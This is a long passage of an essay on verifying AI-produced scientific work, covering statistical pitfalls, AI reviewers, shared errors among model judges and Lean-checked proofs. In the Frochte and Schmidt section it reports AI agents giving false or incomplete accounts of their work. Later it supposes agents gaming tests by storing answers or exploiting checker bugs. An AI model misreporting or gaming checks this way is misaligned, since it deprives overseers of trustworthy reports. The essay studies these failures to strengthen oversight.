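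$$\text{share that are real} = \frac{\pi s}{\pi s + (1 - \pi) f}$$

Here π is the share of proposals that were true before testing, s is the chance that a true one passes, and f is the chance that a false one passes. The result depends heavily on π:

| True before testing | Real among those that pass once | Real among those that pass twice |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 89% | 98% |
| 10% | 47% | 88% |
| 1% | 7% | 39% |

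A positive test is therefore more convincing when the AI system proposes mostly good ideas, and nearly worthless when it produces thousands of weak ones. The figures in the last column also hold only if the two tests make independent errors. A drug that brightens Robin's cells by making them more acidic would pass the same test every time, so the second test should measure the effect in a different way.

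Reporting only the winner makes things worse. If a laboratory tests 20 useless drugs and each has a 5% chance of passing by luck, the chance that at least one passes is

$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 0.64$$

Robin's team seems to have tested roughly this many candidates, so "Robin found a drug that passed" would be weak evidence on its own. But ripasudil's effect wasn't necessarily luck, because another drug with the same target also worked and earlier research had pointed the same way. The best of 20 results is likely to overstate the drug's true effect, since luck helps put it at the top. Measuring that drug again gives a fairer estimate.

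Selection can also happen before laboratory work begins. Ghareeb and colleagues published Robin's hypotheses for ten other diseases but tested only those for macular degeneration, and among these they chose the candidates that a language model had ranked highest. If they had also tested a few drugs from the bottom of the list, they could have found out whether the ranking was useful, because a high failure rate among those drugs would have been as informative as a success among the top-ranked ones.

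### Grading a system's statements by type

Another way to limit selective reporting is to grade many of a system's statements, including those too dull to announce. *Kosmos* (2025) describes an AI system that repeatedly analyses data and searches the literature, then writes a report. Scientists graded 102 statements from the system's reports and judged 79.4% accurate.

| Type of statement | Accurate |
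|---|---|
| Result of a data analysis | 85.5% |
| Finding from the literature | 82.1% |
| Synthesis or interpretation | 57.9% |

For a data statement, the graders tried to reproduce the central result with their own analysis in Python, though their numbers did not have to match exactly. For a literature statement, they looked for published work that supported or contradicted it. They could also answer that they were unsure. The percentages for each type are rough because there were only 102 statements in total, but the gap between synthesis statements and data and literature statements is large.

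Part of that gap could come from accumulated errors. If a synthesis needs one data result and one literature finding, and their errors are independent, both will be right 70% of the time (0.855 × 0.821). If it needs two of each, all four will be right 49% of the time. The observed 57.9% lies between the two, so the system could score this badly even if it always drew the right conclusion from its premises.

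However, graders were told not to reanalyse the data when judging an interpretation. They may therefore have missed some of the inherited errors, in which case faulty reasoning would explain more of the low score. A synthesis can easily go further than its evidence. For example, the data statement "*ABCA1* became three times as active" could be correct even if the interpretation "*ABCA1* helps the cells clear debris" is false.

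Proposed mechanisms are nearly always of this second kind, and they take the most work to check. A scientist can rerun an analysis in an afternoon, but testing whether the drug still works without *ABCA1* requires new cells and a new experiment.

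## AI systems as checkers of scientific work

Scientists graded the 102 statements from Kosmos by hand. A system that writes thousands of statements would need more graders than most fields can spare, so developers have started using other AI systems to do the checking.

### Critics, reviewers, small claims and debates

In the simplest arrangement, a second model looks for faults in the first one's work, like the language model that screened epidemic equations in NIMMGen. Xing's *TRIAGE* describes a version for drug discovery. One agent nominates proteins for a drug to target, and two others try to refute each nomination, one by searching for contrary evidence and the other by simulating perturbations.

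In other systems, a reviewer checks the work at each stage. *GenoMAS* (2025) describes agents that analyse gene-expression data. When a programming agent finishes a piece of code, it sends it to a Code Reviewer agent or, if the decision requires knowledge of biology, to a Domain Expert agent. *MAC-AMP* (2026) describes a system that designs short proteins to kill microbes and evaluates them through a process modelled on a journal's peer review. Several reviewer agents score each candidate, and an "area chair" agent averages the scores and subtracts a penalty if the reviewers disagree.

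A third approach is to split a claim into parts small enough to check separately. Suppose an AI system tells the company that deleting gene G will make its yeast produce more product. A checker could assess whether G encodes the enzyme the system says it does, whether that enzyme uses up a compound the product needs, and whether the yeast has another enzyme that does the same job. Valence Labs' *Towards Reasoning in Virtual Cells* similarly argues that language models can explain cell mechanisms only if their outputs are constrained and verifiable.

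Splitting an explanation into parts makes a false alarm more likely. If a checker wrongly rejects 3% of correct parts, the chance of at least one false alarm in an explanation with ten correct parts is 26% (1 − 0.97¹⁰). The parts can also all pass when the whole is wrong. Each parameter in the *E. coli* whole-cell model had a respectable source, but the simulated cells still took too long to double, at 125 minutes.

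In a debate, two models argue for opposite answers in front of a human judge. Irving and colleagues proposed this in 2018, hoping that people could judge an argument they could not have worked out themselves. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested debate with questions about long stories that only the debaters could read. Human judges picked the right answer 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% without one.

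That is a large gain, but the debaters could quote from the stories, which contained the answers. In biology, a debater may accurately quote a paper that is wrong, and the decisive fact about a cell may not be in any paper. Debate also fails if neither debater notices the fault.

### What a reviewing agent improves

*MechAInistic* (Loecker, Puraja and colleagues, 2026) applied the reviewer arrangement to genome-scale metabolic models. A biologist asks a question in ordinary language, and the system turns it into calculations on a pair of models, one of healthy cells and one of diseased. An Architect agent and a Reviewer agent divide the work.

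The team tried the system on two kinds of immune cell. For B cells in rheumatoid arthritis, it suggested devimistat, an experimental drug. For T cells in multiple sclerosis, it chose the enzyme isocitrate dehydrogenase as the best single target and suggested ivosidenib, an approved drug. Doctors use ivosidenib against cancers with a mutated form of that enzyme, so a reviewer should ask whether the drug would block the normal form well enough to matter in T cells.

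Both suggestions are hypotheses for a laboratory to test. The study's abstract does not compare results with and without the Reviewer, so the two cases are not evidence that the review step improved anything.

Tacke, Busch and colleagues (2026) did make that comparison in *LLM-driven design of physics-constrained constitutive models*, for models of how brain tissue, pig skin and rubber resist stretching and squeezing. A Creator agent writes the model as code, and an Inspector agent reads the code and decides whether it obeys nine physical rules. One rule is that stretching and releasing the material must not create energy. If the Inspector objects, the Creator must revise the model. The team then tested the models numerically at many simulated deformations to find out which ones really obeyed the rules.

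| | Claude Opus 4.7 | Kimi K2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Valid models with no Inspector | 90% | 47% |
| Valid among models the Inspector approved | 95% | 60% |
| The same, if the Inspector could run the numerical tests | 93% | 83% |
| Valid among models the Inspector rejected without the tests | 97% | 37% |

The last row of the Opus figures shows that the models the Inspector rejected were valid slightly more often than the ones it approved, so its objections did not separate good models from bad. Tacke and colleagues regard this as desirable caution. But the Inspector objected to only about 15% of first proposals. If 3% of the proposals it objected to were faulty, it caught about one fault in every 220 proposals, which is too few to explain the rise from 90% to 95%. With about 120 models in each arrangement, that rise amounts to six models and could easily be due to chance.

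Kimi's Inspector was more useful. Most of the models it rejected did break a rule, and the biggest improvement came when it could run the numerical tests. Like the scoring in Shetty and Braga-Neto's software, those tests don't use a language model. When such a test exists, running it on every model seems better than letting an agent decide when to run it, because Opus sometimes had high confidence in a wrong answer and skipped the test.

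### Judging which research is sound

The Inspector had nine written rules to apply. Nobody has a comparable list for judging whether a research plan is sound or worth pursuing, and the evidence that AI checkers can do this well is weaker.

A model's strictness can depend heavily on the prompt. *SoundnessBench* (2026) compared models' verdicts on research proposals with those of experts. With a standard prompt, Llama 3.3 70B recognised only 5.4% of the unsound proposals and accepted all the sound ones. With a more aggressive prompt, it recognised 55.6% of the unsound proposals but misjudged about a quarter of the sound ones. Llama 3.3 70B is an old model and newer ones may do better, but anyone using an AI reviewer should measure both kinds of error with the exact prompt they plan to use.

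*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could choose the better of two AI safety research proposals. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, and experienced researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The team kept 92 pairs of proposals in which the researchers felt confident and the scores differed by at least two points. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers' choice on 60% of these pairs, and the team estimated that another researcher would agree on 77%.

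Guessing would give 50%, and with so few pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about 10 points either way. Almost all the models scored within two standard deviations of chance. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the strongest models on general tests of AI agents.

Fable 5 did better, at 69%, on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different research questions. If both figures come from the same set-up, it got only about 4 of the other 18 pairs right. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that this happens because, when both proposals address the same question, models put too much weight on how directly each one answers it.

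The human figure is an upper estimate for everyday judgement, because the team selected pairs on which people were likely to agree. Before discussion and filtering, the researchers agreed only 53% of the time. The answer key is expert opinion. Nobody carried out the projects in the 92 pairs to see which one in each pair taught more, so a model that disagreed with the experts was not necessarily wrong.

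### When checkers share their blind spots

If one AI checker is mediocre, an obvious remedy is to add another. Suppose two checkers each miss 10% of faults. If their misses are independent, both miss the same fault 10% × 10% = 1% of the time. If they have the same blind spots, both miss up to 10%, and the extra checker adds nothing. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for the cases in between. When each checker misses a share p, it becomes

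$$\text{both miss} = p^2 + \rho\, p(1 - p)$$

where ρ is the correlation between their errors. It is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if the checkers miss exactly the same faults. For p = 10%:

| Correlation ρ | Faults that both checkers miss |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 0.26 | 3.3% |
| 0.36 | 4.2% |
| 1 | 10% |

The two middle values come from an experiment in which 15 models judged the same factual statements. Gorbett and colleagues read the verdicts both from the models' written answers and with probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activity. With one kind of probe, the correlation averaged 0.36 for pairs of models from the same family and 0.26 for pairs from different families.

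A checker from a different company makes different mistakes, which is why many developers choose one, but the benefit is small. Two models from the same family both accepted 9.8% of false statements, compared with 8.9% for two models from different families. With another kind of probe, mixing families slightly increased the rate. The rate for individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, mostly because some models were more accurate than others. When a laboratory adds a checker, the checker's accuracy therefore matters more than which company made it.

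Gorbett and colleagues also describe a way to find some shared errors without knowing the right answers. They ask each checker about a statement and its opposite, such as "this mutant grows on acetate" and "this mutant does not grow on acetate". A checker that accepts both must be wrong about one of them. After correcting for the models' tendency to answer yes, the team found that this method exposed between 30% and 78% of the false statements that two models had both accepted in their written answers. In the remaining cases, at least one model answered both questions wrongly but consistently, which the method cannot distinguish from answering both correctly.

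Larger panels have the same problem. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether one sentence followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. The number of independent votes in a panel of k judges is roughly

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k - 1)\,\bar{\phi}}$$

where $\bar{\phi}$ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. Here it was 0.391, so nine judges were worth 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2. Even an unlimited number of such judges would be worth only 1/0.391, or about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 items, when independent errors would produce fewer than one such item. When they all gave the same answer, it was right 91% of the time.

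Some of those shared errors may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences. Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer and deliberately included many items on which people disagreed. But models also share errors on questions with firmer answers. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions.

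Better models may not solve this, because *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models had more similar errors. None of these studies used biological models, but checkers in biology could easily pick up the same mistakes from the papers and databases they all learn from. A panel like the one in MAC-AMP, which penalises disagreement, would apply no penalty when every reviewer makes the same mistake.

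### A motor that made energy

Frochte and Schmidt (2026), in *LLM Agents as Suppliers of Physical System Models*, found that AI agents using language models from different companies produced the same wrong numbers. They gave the agents descriptions and measurements of simple machines and asked for simulations in Modelica, a language for modelling physical systems. On a task with a sled and a spring, eight runs using language models from four companies all got the sled's mass wrong by about 2.5%. Two of the runs gave masses that agreed to four significant figures.

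The force on the sled changed in sudden steps, but the agents in all eight runs joined the recorded points with straight lines, which turned each step into a short ramp. The best fit to this distorted input had the wrong mass. Someone comparing the companies' answers would probably have taken their agreement as confirmation.

Another result is closer to the problem of checking a cell model. In a task about modeling a battery that drives a motor, one agent's model matched every measurement to within 1.03 times the noise and passed five experiments that no agent had seen. But over 20 seconds, the simulated motor took in 31.4 kilojoules of electrical energy and delivered 59.2 kilojoules of mechanical energy.

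In a motor of this type, a single constant k links voltage v to speed ω, and torque τ to current i:

$$v = k\,\omega, \qquad \tau = k\,i$$

Multiplying the left equation by i and the right one by ω gives kωi in both cases, so electrical power in equals mechanical power out. The agent fitted the two constants separately and got 0.614 and 1.158, so its modeled motor put out 1.885 times the energy it took in. The measurements could not reveal the error, because the model's values for battery voltage, circuit resistance and inductance were too low by a matching factor, which left the current and speed unchanged. This is the identifiability problem again, and more data of the same kind would not have helped.

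Comparing power in with power out exposed the fault at once. Frochte and Schmidt applied this check to 68 models, and only this one failed. Testing whether a metabolic model produces energy from nothing works on the same principle, and neither check needs an AI reviewer.

An AI reviewer that reads only the agent's report can easily miss problems that are plain in the model. Six models of the battery and motor matched the measurements but broke a rule about which components the agents could use, and no agent flagged a breach in its report. In another case, the report listed nearly perfect parameter values, but the agent had never written them into the file, and the model it delivered had an error 750 times the noise.

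Agents can misreport other kinds of research work too. Frochte and Schmidt cite an earlier study in which agents had to get research software and similar materials working. In more than half of the failures, the agent stopped because it had decided the work was done, and most of those agents reported a status that a hidden check did not confirm.

The agents could have detected many of the Modelica failures without an outside checker. The language models that succeeded at least once had 58 failed runs on the simulated machines. In 39 of these, the model the agent built did not fit even the data used to build it. The agent knew the noise level and could have checked the fit with one division. In 23 of the 39, the agent mentioned a problem in its report but delivered the model anyway.

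Frochte and Schmidt then repeated three combinations of task and language model that had often failed in this way. When the instructions stated how large an error was acceptable, 13 of 24 runs succeeded, compared with none of nine under the original instructions. One language model still exceeded the error limit on its own data in six runs on the sled task, but all six reports recorded this failure.

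## Which checks carry over to AI output beyond human comprehension

An error limit works equally well for a model of a sled, a battery or a cell, and the person applying it doesn't need to understand the model. The same is true of most of the practices in the earlier sections, so scientists could try them on AI output in any field, including output that nobody could understand however long they studied it. But each practice depends on an assumption, and AI output meets some of these assumptions much better than others.

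### The practices one by one

| Practice | What it assumes | Verdict for AI output nobody can follow |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency checks | Any right answer obeys known rules that a program can compute | Run them first, but a pass rules out only certain errors |
| Modular tests | The output splits into parts that people can measure separately | Use them if the AI system delivers such parts, and test the whole too |
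| Held-out experiments | Nothing about the test influenced the output | Use measurements made after the output was final |
| Benchmark organisms | Success on a familiar case carries over to an unfamiliar one | Good for rejecting a system, weak for approving one |
| Baselines | The field has a sensible simple prediction and a fair score | Use them for every prediction |
| Experiments that separate rivals | Someone can name the rivals and carry out the experiment | The best evidence about mechanism, but only against the named rivals |

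Consistency checks suit any science in which quantities have to balance. Programs can check whether the totals balance for atoms in a proposed reaction, energy in a simulated motor, or people in an epidemic model, whether a person or an AI wrote the equations. They can't check a proposed cause of a disease written in prose, because it contains no quantities to balance.

Modular tests work well for AI-written engineering models. A simulator of a power station can have separate parts for the boiler and the turbine, and engineers can compare each part with measurements from the real equipment. The buyer of an AI-generated model can often insist that it be built from separate parts. A trained network usually isn't divided this way, so people can test only its predictions.

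Held-out experiments assume that the test data had no influence on the model, but Scorzato (2024), in *Reliability and Interpretability in Science and Deep Learning*, points out that data can influence a design indirectly. If researchers read an article that used certain data before they designed a network, then strictly speaking they shouldn't test the network on those data. By that standard, very few published measurements are held out from a language model trained on much of the scientific literature. Weather forecasters get new test data every day, but researchers studying a rare disease may wait years for enough new patients.

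Other sciences also have familiar test cases like *E. coli*, such as well-measured materials and standard image collections. Scorzato notes that most image recognition research relies on a few popular collections, so successful networks may be overfitted to them. AI systems also tend to perform best on the subjects with the largest literature, which makes a familiar case an especially easy test. The company with the obscure yeast has good reason to reject a system that fails on *E. coli*, but it learns little about its yeast from a system that succeeds.

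Comparison with a simple baseline works for almost every kind of AI output. A weather model has to beat a forecast that tomorrow will be like today, and a materials model has to beat copying the value for the most similar known material. A single proposed mechanism has no obvious baseline, but a laboratory can compare the success rate of a batch of proposals with that of proposals from an expert or a random draw.

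Rival explanations are easiest to tell apart in laboratory sciences, where researchers can block an enzyme or change a temperature. Astronomers can't intervene in a star, so they have to look for natural events that distinguish the explanations. In any field, an AI system can help list rival explanations, but experiments chosen to distinguish between those on the list may not reveal one that is missing.

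### How far testing alone can go

In the pilot test of a virtual cell, 20 passes out of 20 still left room for a failure rate of about 14%. The same calculation works for any number of independent tests, n. Setting the chance of n passes in a row to 5% gives an upper limit on the failure rate q:

$$(1-q)^n = 0.05 \quad \Rightarrow \quad q = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. A system with a failure rate above this limit would pass all n tests less than 5% of the time, so the limit holds with 95% confidence. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended the rule to surgeons for samples of more than 30. A surgeon with no serious complications in 60 operations, for example, can rule out only a complication rate above 5%.

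| Tests passed with no failure | Upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 30 | 10% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Each tenfold reduction in the limit takes ten times as many tests. A single failure in 300 tests raises the limit from 1% to about 1.6%. Cell models fail far too often to need this refinement. The *E. coli* model iML1515, at the 93.8% accuracy that Bernstein and colleagues measured, would fail about 19 tests out of 300.

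O'Reilly's textbook page *Case Summary* states that the tests must be independent and have a constant chance of failure. Gene tests are often not independent. Bernstein and colleagues found that correcting one gene usually changed the result on every food. If the company tests 30 mutants on 10 foods each, the 300 results may therefore give little more information than 30 would, which puts the limit nearer 10% than 1%.

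The limit also applies only to cases like those sampled, and it describes an average over them. Suppose 1% of the yeast's genes are of a rare kind, and the model is wrong about all of them but right about everything else. With that 1% failure rate, it would pass 300 random tests about 5% of the time, but it would be useless to anyone who plans to delete one of the rare genes. To get a 1% limit for those genes, the company would need to run 300 tests on them alone, and the yeast may not have that many.

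### When the output has adapted to the test

The 3/n rule assumes that nobody chose the model because it passed. Suppose an AI system writes 1,000 models of the yeast, each of which is wrong about 10% of genes, and a laboratory checks them all against the same 60 genes. One such model has a 0.18% chance of passing every test (0.9⁶⁰). If the models make independent errors, the chance that at least one of them passes is

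$$1 - (1 - 0.0018)^{1000} \approx 0.83$$

The company would probably end up with a model that had passed 60 tests out of 60. The rule would then give a limit of 5% for its failure rate, but the true rate is 10%. Testing that model on 60 new genes would almost certainly reveal the discrepancy.

The analogy between testing cell models and testing AI systems weakens here because a cell does not adapt to the test. Whether a mutant grows on acetate doesn't depend on the score a modeller hopes for. AI output often does depend on the test, because developers train systems on test-like data, keep the versions that score best, or let an agent revise its work until it passes. An agent that can see which tests it failed could store the right answer to each one and pass them all without modelling any biology.

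People also adjust models to fit tests. Weaver and colleagues did, but they worked through the errors one at a time. When an AI system makes many changes at once, its developers may not know which ones raise the test score without making the model more accurate. Teams can exploit a scoring rule in the same way, which is why the Arc Institute doubled the number of metrics for its second Virtual Cell Challenge.

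One option is to hide the test, but this works only if the system's developers get little information back. Suppose a hidden test consists of 100 foods, and the organisers report how many answers are right. A team could change one answer at a time, see whether the score rises or falls, and know every answer after about 100 submissions. Organisers therefore have to limit submissions and keep a separate set for the final ranking, but nobody can use the data they hold back to build a better model. Once organisers publish the hidden answers, future systems can learn them, so the next contest needs new data.

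A second answer is to run new experiments after the developers have frozen the model, so that it can't have been trained on the results. The laboratory should choose the cases at random from those that matter to it, because a developer would naturally pick the most promising ones. Random checks would also have been a good way to test DeepECTransformer's predictions about enzymes.

The drawback is cost. If building and growing one mutant costs $1,000 (an invented figure), a 10% limit costs $30,000, a 1% limit costs $300,000 and a 0.1% limit costs $3 million. These totals apply only if the model never fails a test. If it fails and the developers revise it, the laboratory has to start again. An AI system that is updated every few months could easily change faster than anyone can test it.

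Independent laboratories can catch a mistake that one laboratory makes every time. In the pooled cultures that Bernstein and colleagues analysed, mutants survived partly on vitamins from their neighbours, and repeating the experiment the same way would have given the same misleading result. A laboratory that grew each mutant alone could have found the discrepancy. An outside laboratory also has less reason to report only the successes. However, the company has to pay for the experiment twice, and someone has to settle any disagreements between the laboratories.

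### Mathematics has a checker that biology lacks

Mathematicians can accept some AI output that almost nobody follows, without relying on spot checks. Hales (2026) defines a formal proof in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* as one checked exhaustively at the level of the foundations of mathematics and the rules of logic. In Lean, a popular program for this, a small component called the kernel, which everything else depends on, checks every step, so it doesn't matter whether a mathematician or a language model wrote the proof.

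AI has made formal proofs much quicker to write. Hales reports that people took about 20 work-years to write a 500,000-line formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres. In 2026, Anthropic's AI produced a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days.

In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous statement about a function closely connected to the prime numbers. He had made it with the AI model Claude, and it consisted of 17 million lines of Lean. According to Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, a version in ordinary language runs to about 60,000 pages, and Alpöge did not publish it. One day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*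 (2026) certified the proof as correct. They had checked four things:

1. **The statement is right.** It comes from Mathlib, a library of formal mathematics, and experts had already vetted it.
2. **The code compiles.** Dozens of people ran it and got the same exported proof.
3. **The code proves that statement.** Two independent tools compared the theorem in Alpöge's code with the one in Mathlib.
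4. **The proof is valid.** Several checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted it.

People had to read only the statement and the definitions behind it, and programs checked the rest. On the day of Alpöge's release, another mathematician posted a 940-page draft proof of a more general version of the hypothesis, written by Alessandro Masullo without AI. People could read that proof, but *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that readers using AI models found problems in it within hours.

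The four criteria come from the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, who set them out in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). The part that people still have to check is also easy to get wrong. Fermat's Last Theorem says that $a^n + b^n = c^n$ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is 3 or more. Buzzard shows a two-line Lean version that looks right but is false, because Lean's natural numbers include zero and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts it as a well-formed statement, though nobody could prove it.

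Some theorems take many lines just to state. Stating the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the building blocks of a large family of mathematical objects, takes about 5,600 lines of AI-written definitions, and Buzzard had not met anyone who had carefully checked the hardest of them. He also found that for about 38 of the 290 OpenAI theorems that came with Lean code, the code did not state the paper's main theorem.

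A certificate therefore covers only what the code states. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) compares OpenAI's written proof about the equations of fluid flow with the accompanying Lean proof and finds that the two don't correspond. The formal proof passed Lean's check, but that was no evidence that the written argument was sound.

The checker can also have bugs. In July 2026, Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* described a false proof that both Lean and a second, independent checker had accepted. Mathematicians, unlike biologists, could respond by proving things about the checker itself. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes a new checker with a formal proof that it is consistent, provided that standard set theory is. Claude wrote both the checker and the proof under close supervision. A copy of the checker in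 another programming language guards against errors in the software that runs the first one.

These precautions matter more when AI systems write the proofs, since a system rewarded for passing the check might look for a bug to exploit. Breitner, who supervised the work on the new checker, wrote in *Riemann con leche* (2026) of not yet having seen an AI agent try this without being told to.

Some of this would work for cell models. The claim that the toy cell's growth cannot exceed 4 has a one-line proof, because growth is $(v_1 + 4v_3)/6$, uptake $v_1$ is at most 12 and respiration $v_3$ is at most 3. For a model with thousands of reactions, the software that computes the highest growth rate can also return a weight for each limit. Anyone can then use these weights to confirm, with only multiplication and addition, that no higher rate is possible, without repeating the search or understanding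 the network.

But this proves a statement only about the model. To conclude that the real yeast cannot grow faster than 4, the company also needs to know that respiration in the yeast never exceeds 3 and that the model includes every relevant reaction. Those premises come from measurements, which can be wrong or incomplete. Lean can check reasoning from premises that mathematicians have agreed to accept, but biologists have no complete set of premises about a cell. This is one form of the gap between closed and open systems that Oreskes and colleagues described.

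### Whether trust requires understanding

In *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, Humphreys (2008) called a process epistemically opaque to a person who doesn't know everything in it that bears on whether the result is justified. The process is essentially opaque if the limits of human nature prevent the person from knowing all of this. A list of 13,000 reactions is opaque to someone who hasn't read it, but a patient person could read it all. The billions of calculations in a whole-cell simulation are essentially opaque, because no one could examine them all in a lifetime.

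Humphreys concluded that people are no longer at the centre of how science produces knowledge and now have to evaluate methods that exceed their own abilities. In *Grounds for trust*, Durán and Formanek (2018) proposed a way to do this, called computational reliabilism. On this view, researchers are justified in believing a simulation's result, even if they can't follow the steps, as long as the simulation is a reliable process, meaning one that gives trustworthy results most of the time. Durán and Formanek borrow an example from the philosopher Alvin Goldman, in which a good espresso from a reliable machine will probably be followed by another, unlike a lucky cup from a bad machine.

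To find out whether a simulation is reliable, they list four sources of evidence. Most of them are harder to apply to AI:

- **Verification and validation.** Durán and Formanek consider these among the stronger sources. They still work for AI output, within the limits described above.
- **Robustness.** If quite different models give the same result, it is less likely to come from a quirk of one of them. This is weaker when AI models share errors, as they often do.
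- **A history of successes and failures.** A new version of an AI system has hardly any history of its own, and its predecessor's record may not apply.
- **Expert knowledge.** Durán and Formanek consider this rather weak by itself, and it is weaker still when the output goes beyond what experts know.

They also require evidence that the sources are themselves reliable, but acknowledge that they can't say where this chain of justification ends. In practice, a laboratory that relies on an AI reviewer needs to know how often the reviewer is wrong, and someone has to check that too. The same question arises even for Lean. Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026) describes believing a Lean-checked result as basically an appeal to authority.

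Scorzato disagrees, arguing that nobody can plausibly assess a model's reliability by statistics alone and that interpretability is a precondition. However much data scientists collect, infinitely many models fit it, and these models can make different predictions about the next case. Any estimate of a model's error therefore rests on assumptions that go beyond the data. Scientists can examine a theory's assumptions when they are few and simple, but a deep neural network's assumptions are too complex to examine, which leaves scientists little basis for estimating how wrong the network might be in new conditions. *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics*, a 2026 paper on trust in such models, similarly holds that without interpretability nobody can tell whether a model will generalise.

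Scorzato's own example shows that understanding a model isn't enough either. Newton's laws are about as easy to interpret as a theory can be, yet physicists tested them for more than two centuries before discovering that they fail outside the conditions tested until then. Understanding a model can help someone anticipate where it will fail, for instance by noticing that a metabolic model has no reaction for taking up a certain sugar, but it doesn't guarantee that they will.

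The two sides also agree more than they first appear to. Scorzato accepts that a model needs no separate assessment when someone independently checks each of its suggestions, as in a search for new drugs. A laboratory that used CellGemma to find compounds and then tested them on cancer cells was relying on the tests. This concession doesn't apply when there is no time to check, or when the laboratory needs to know how many good drugs the model missed.

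Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, accept reliabilism for predictions but reject it for claims about mechanism. Scientists often train a network, use another program to explain what the network relies on, and treat the explanation as a discovery about nature. Oh and Jin point out that tests of reliability compare the network's predictions with real outcomes, and tests of faithfulness compare the explanation with the network. Neither compares the explanation with how the real system works, so even perfect results on both would not show that the explanation is true of that system.

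A network could predict every ordinary decay curve perfectly for the compound that leaves the cell by two routes, and a faithful explanation of the network might be that it uses a single rate. That explanation would be true of the network but not of the cell. Oh and Jin acknowledge that such explanations can suggest hypotheses if other theory or experiments support taking them seriously.

The reliabilists seem to have the better case when a model is used for prediction within tested conditions. A company can use a yeast model that nobody understands if the model has passed enough fresh tests on the strains and foods that matter. If the conditions change, the best remedy is to run more tests under the new ones. When such tests are impossible or too dangerous, understanding is one of the few remaining sources of evidence, and the argument for requiring it is much stronger.

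### More evidence for riskier decisions

How much testing a model needs depends on what happens if it is wrong. Tatka and colleagues report that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) defines a model's credibility as evidence-based trust in its ability to predict for a particular context of use. The same model can therefore be credible for one use but not another.

V&V 40, a standard from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers for computer models of medical devices, bases the amount of evidence a model needs on the model's risk. That risk combines how much the model influences a decision, compared with other evidence, and how serious the consequences of a wrong decision would be.

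The FDA proposed a similar approach for AI in its *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence To Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025), which concerns drugs and biological products. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2025) describes the proposal's seven-step process for judging whether an AI model's output is credible for a specific use, given the model's risk. In the last step, the user decides whether the model is adequate for that use. *New FDA-Guidance for Industry draft on AI* adds that the FDA emphasises monitoring a model for as long as people use it, since its performance can change.

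The document was issued as a draft in January 2025, and Davies (2026), in *The FDA*, still described it as a draft in February 2026. Biologists who model cells have even less guidance. When Tatka and colleagues reviewed the field in 2023, systems biology had many standards for formatting and sharing models but no widely used standard for their credibility.

The company could apply the same principle itself:

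| Use of the yeast model | Influence of the model | Cost of an error | Reasonable demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing which strains to build first | Low, because the laboratory grows each one | Some months of work | Beat a simple baseline |
| Choosing one strain for a new factory | High, if growth tests are few | The factory's output | Fresh tests on similar strains, with a failure rate below about 10% |
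| Deciding that a strain is safe to eat without testing it | Total | Harm to people | More evidence than growth tests can provide |

The 10% in the table is a judgement, and a more cautious company might demand 1% and pay for ten times as many tests. Even 3,000 correct growth predictions would be the wrong kind of evidence for food safety, because a strain's growth is a poor indicator of whether it produces a toxin.

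The model's influence can also grow without anyone deciding that it should. Suppose the company grows every strain the model recommends, and the first 30 all perform as predicted. A manager might reasonably want to save money by skipping the growth tests. Those 30 successes support a failure rate below about 10%, which was good enough when the laboratory caught every mistake. Once the tests stop, a mistake goes straight to the factory, and the company no longer collects the results it would need to notice that the model had begun to fail.
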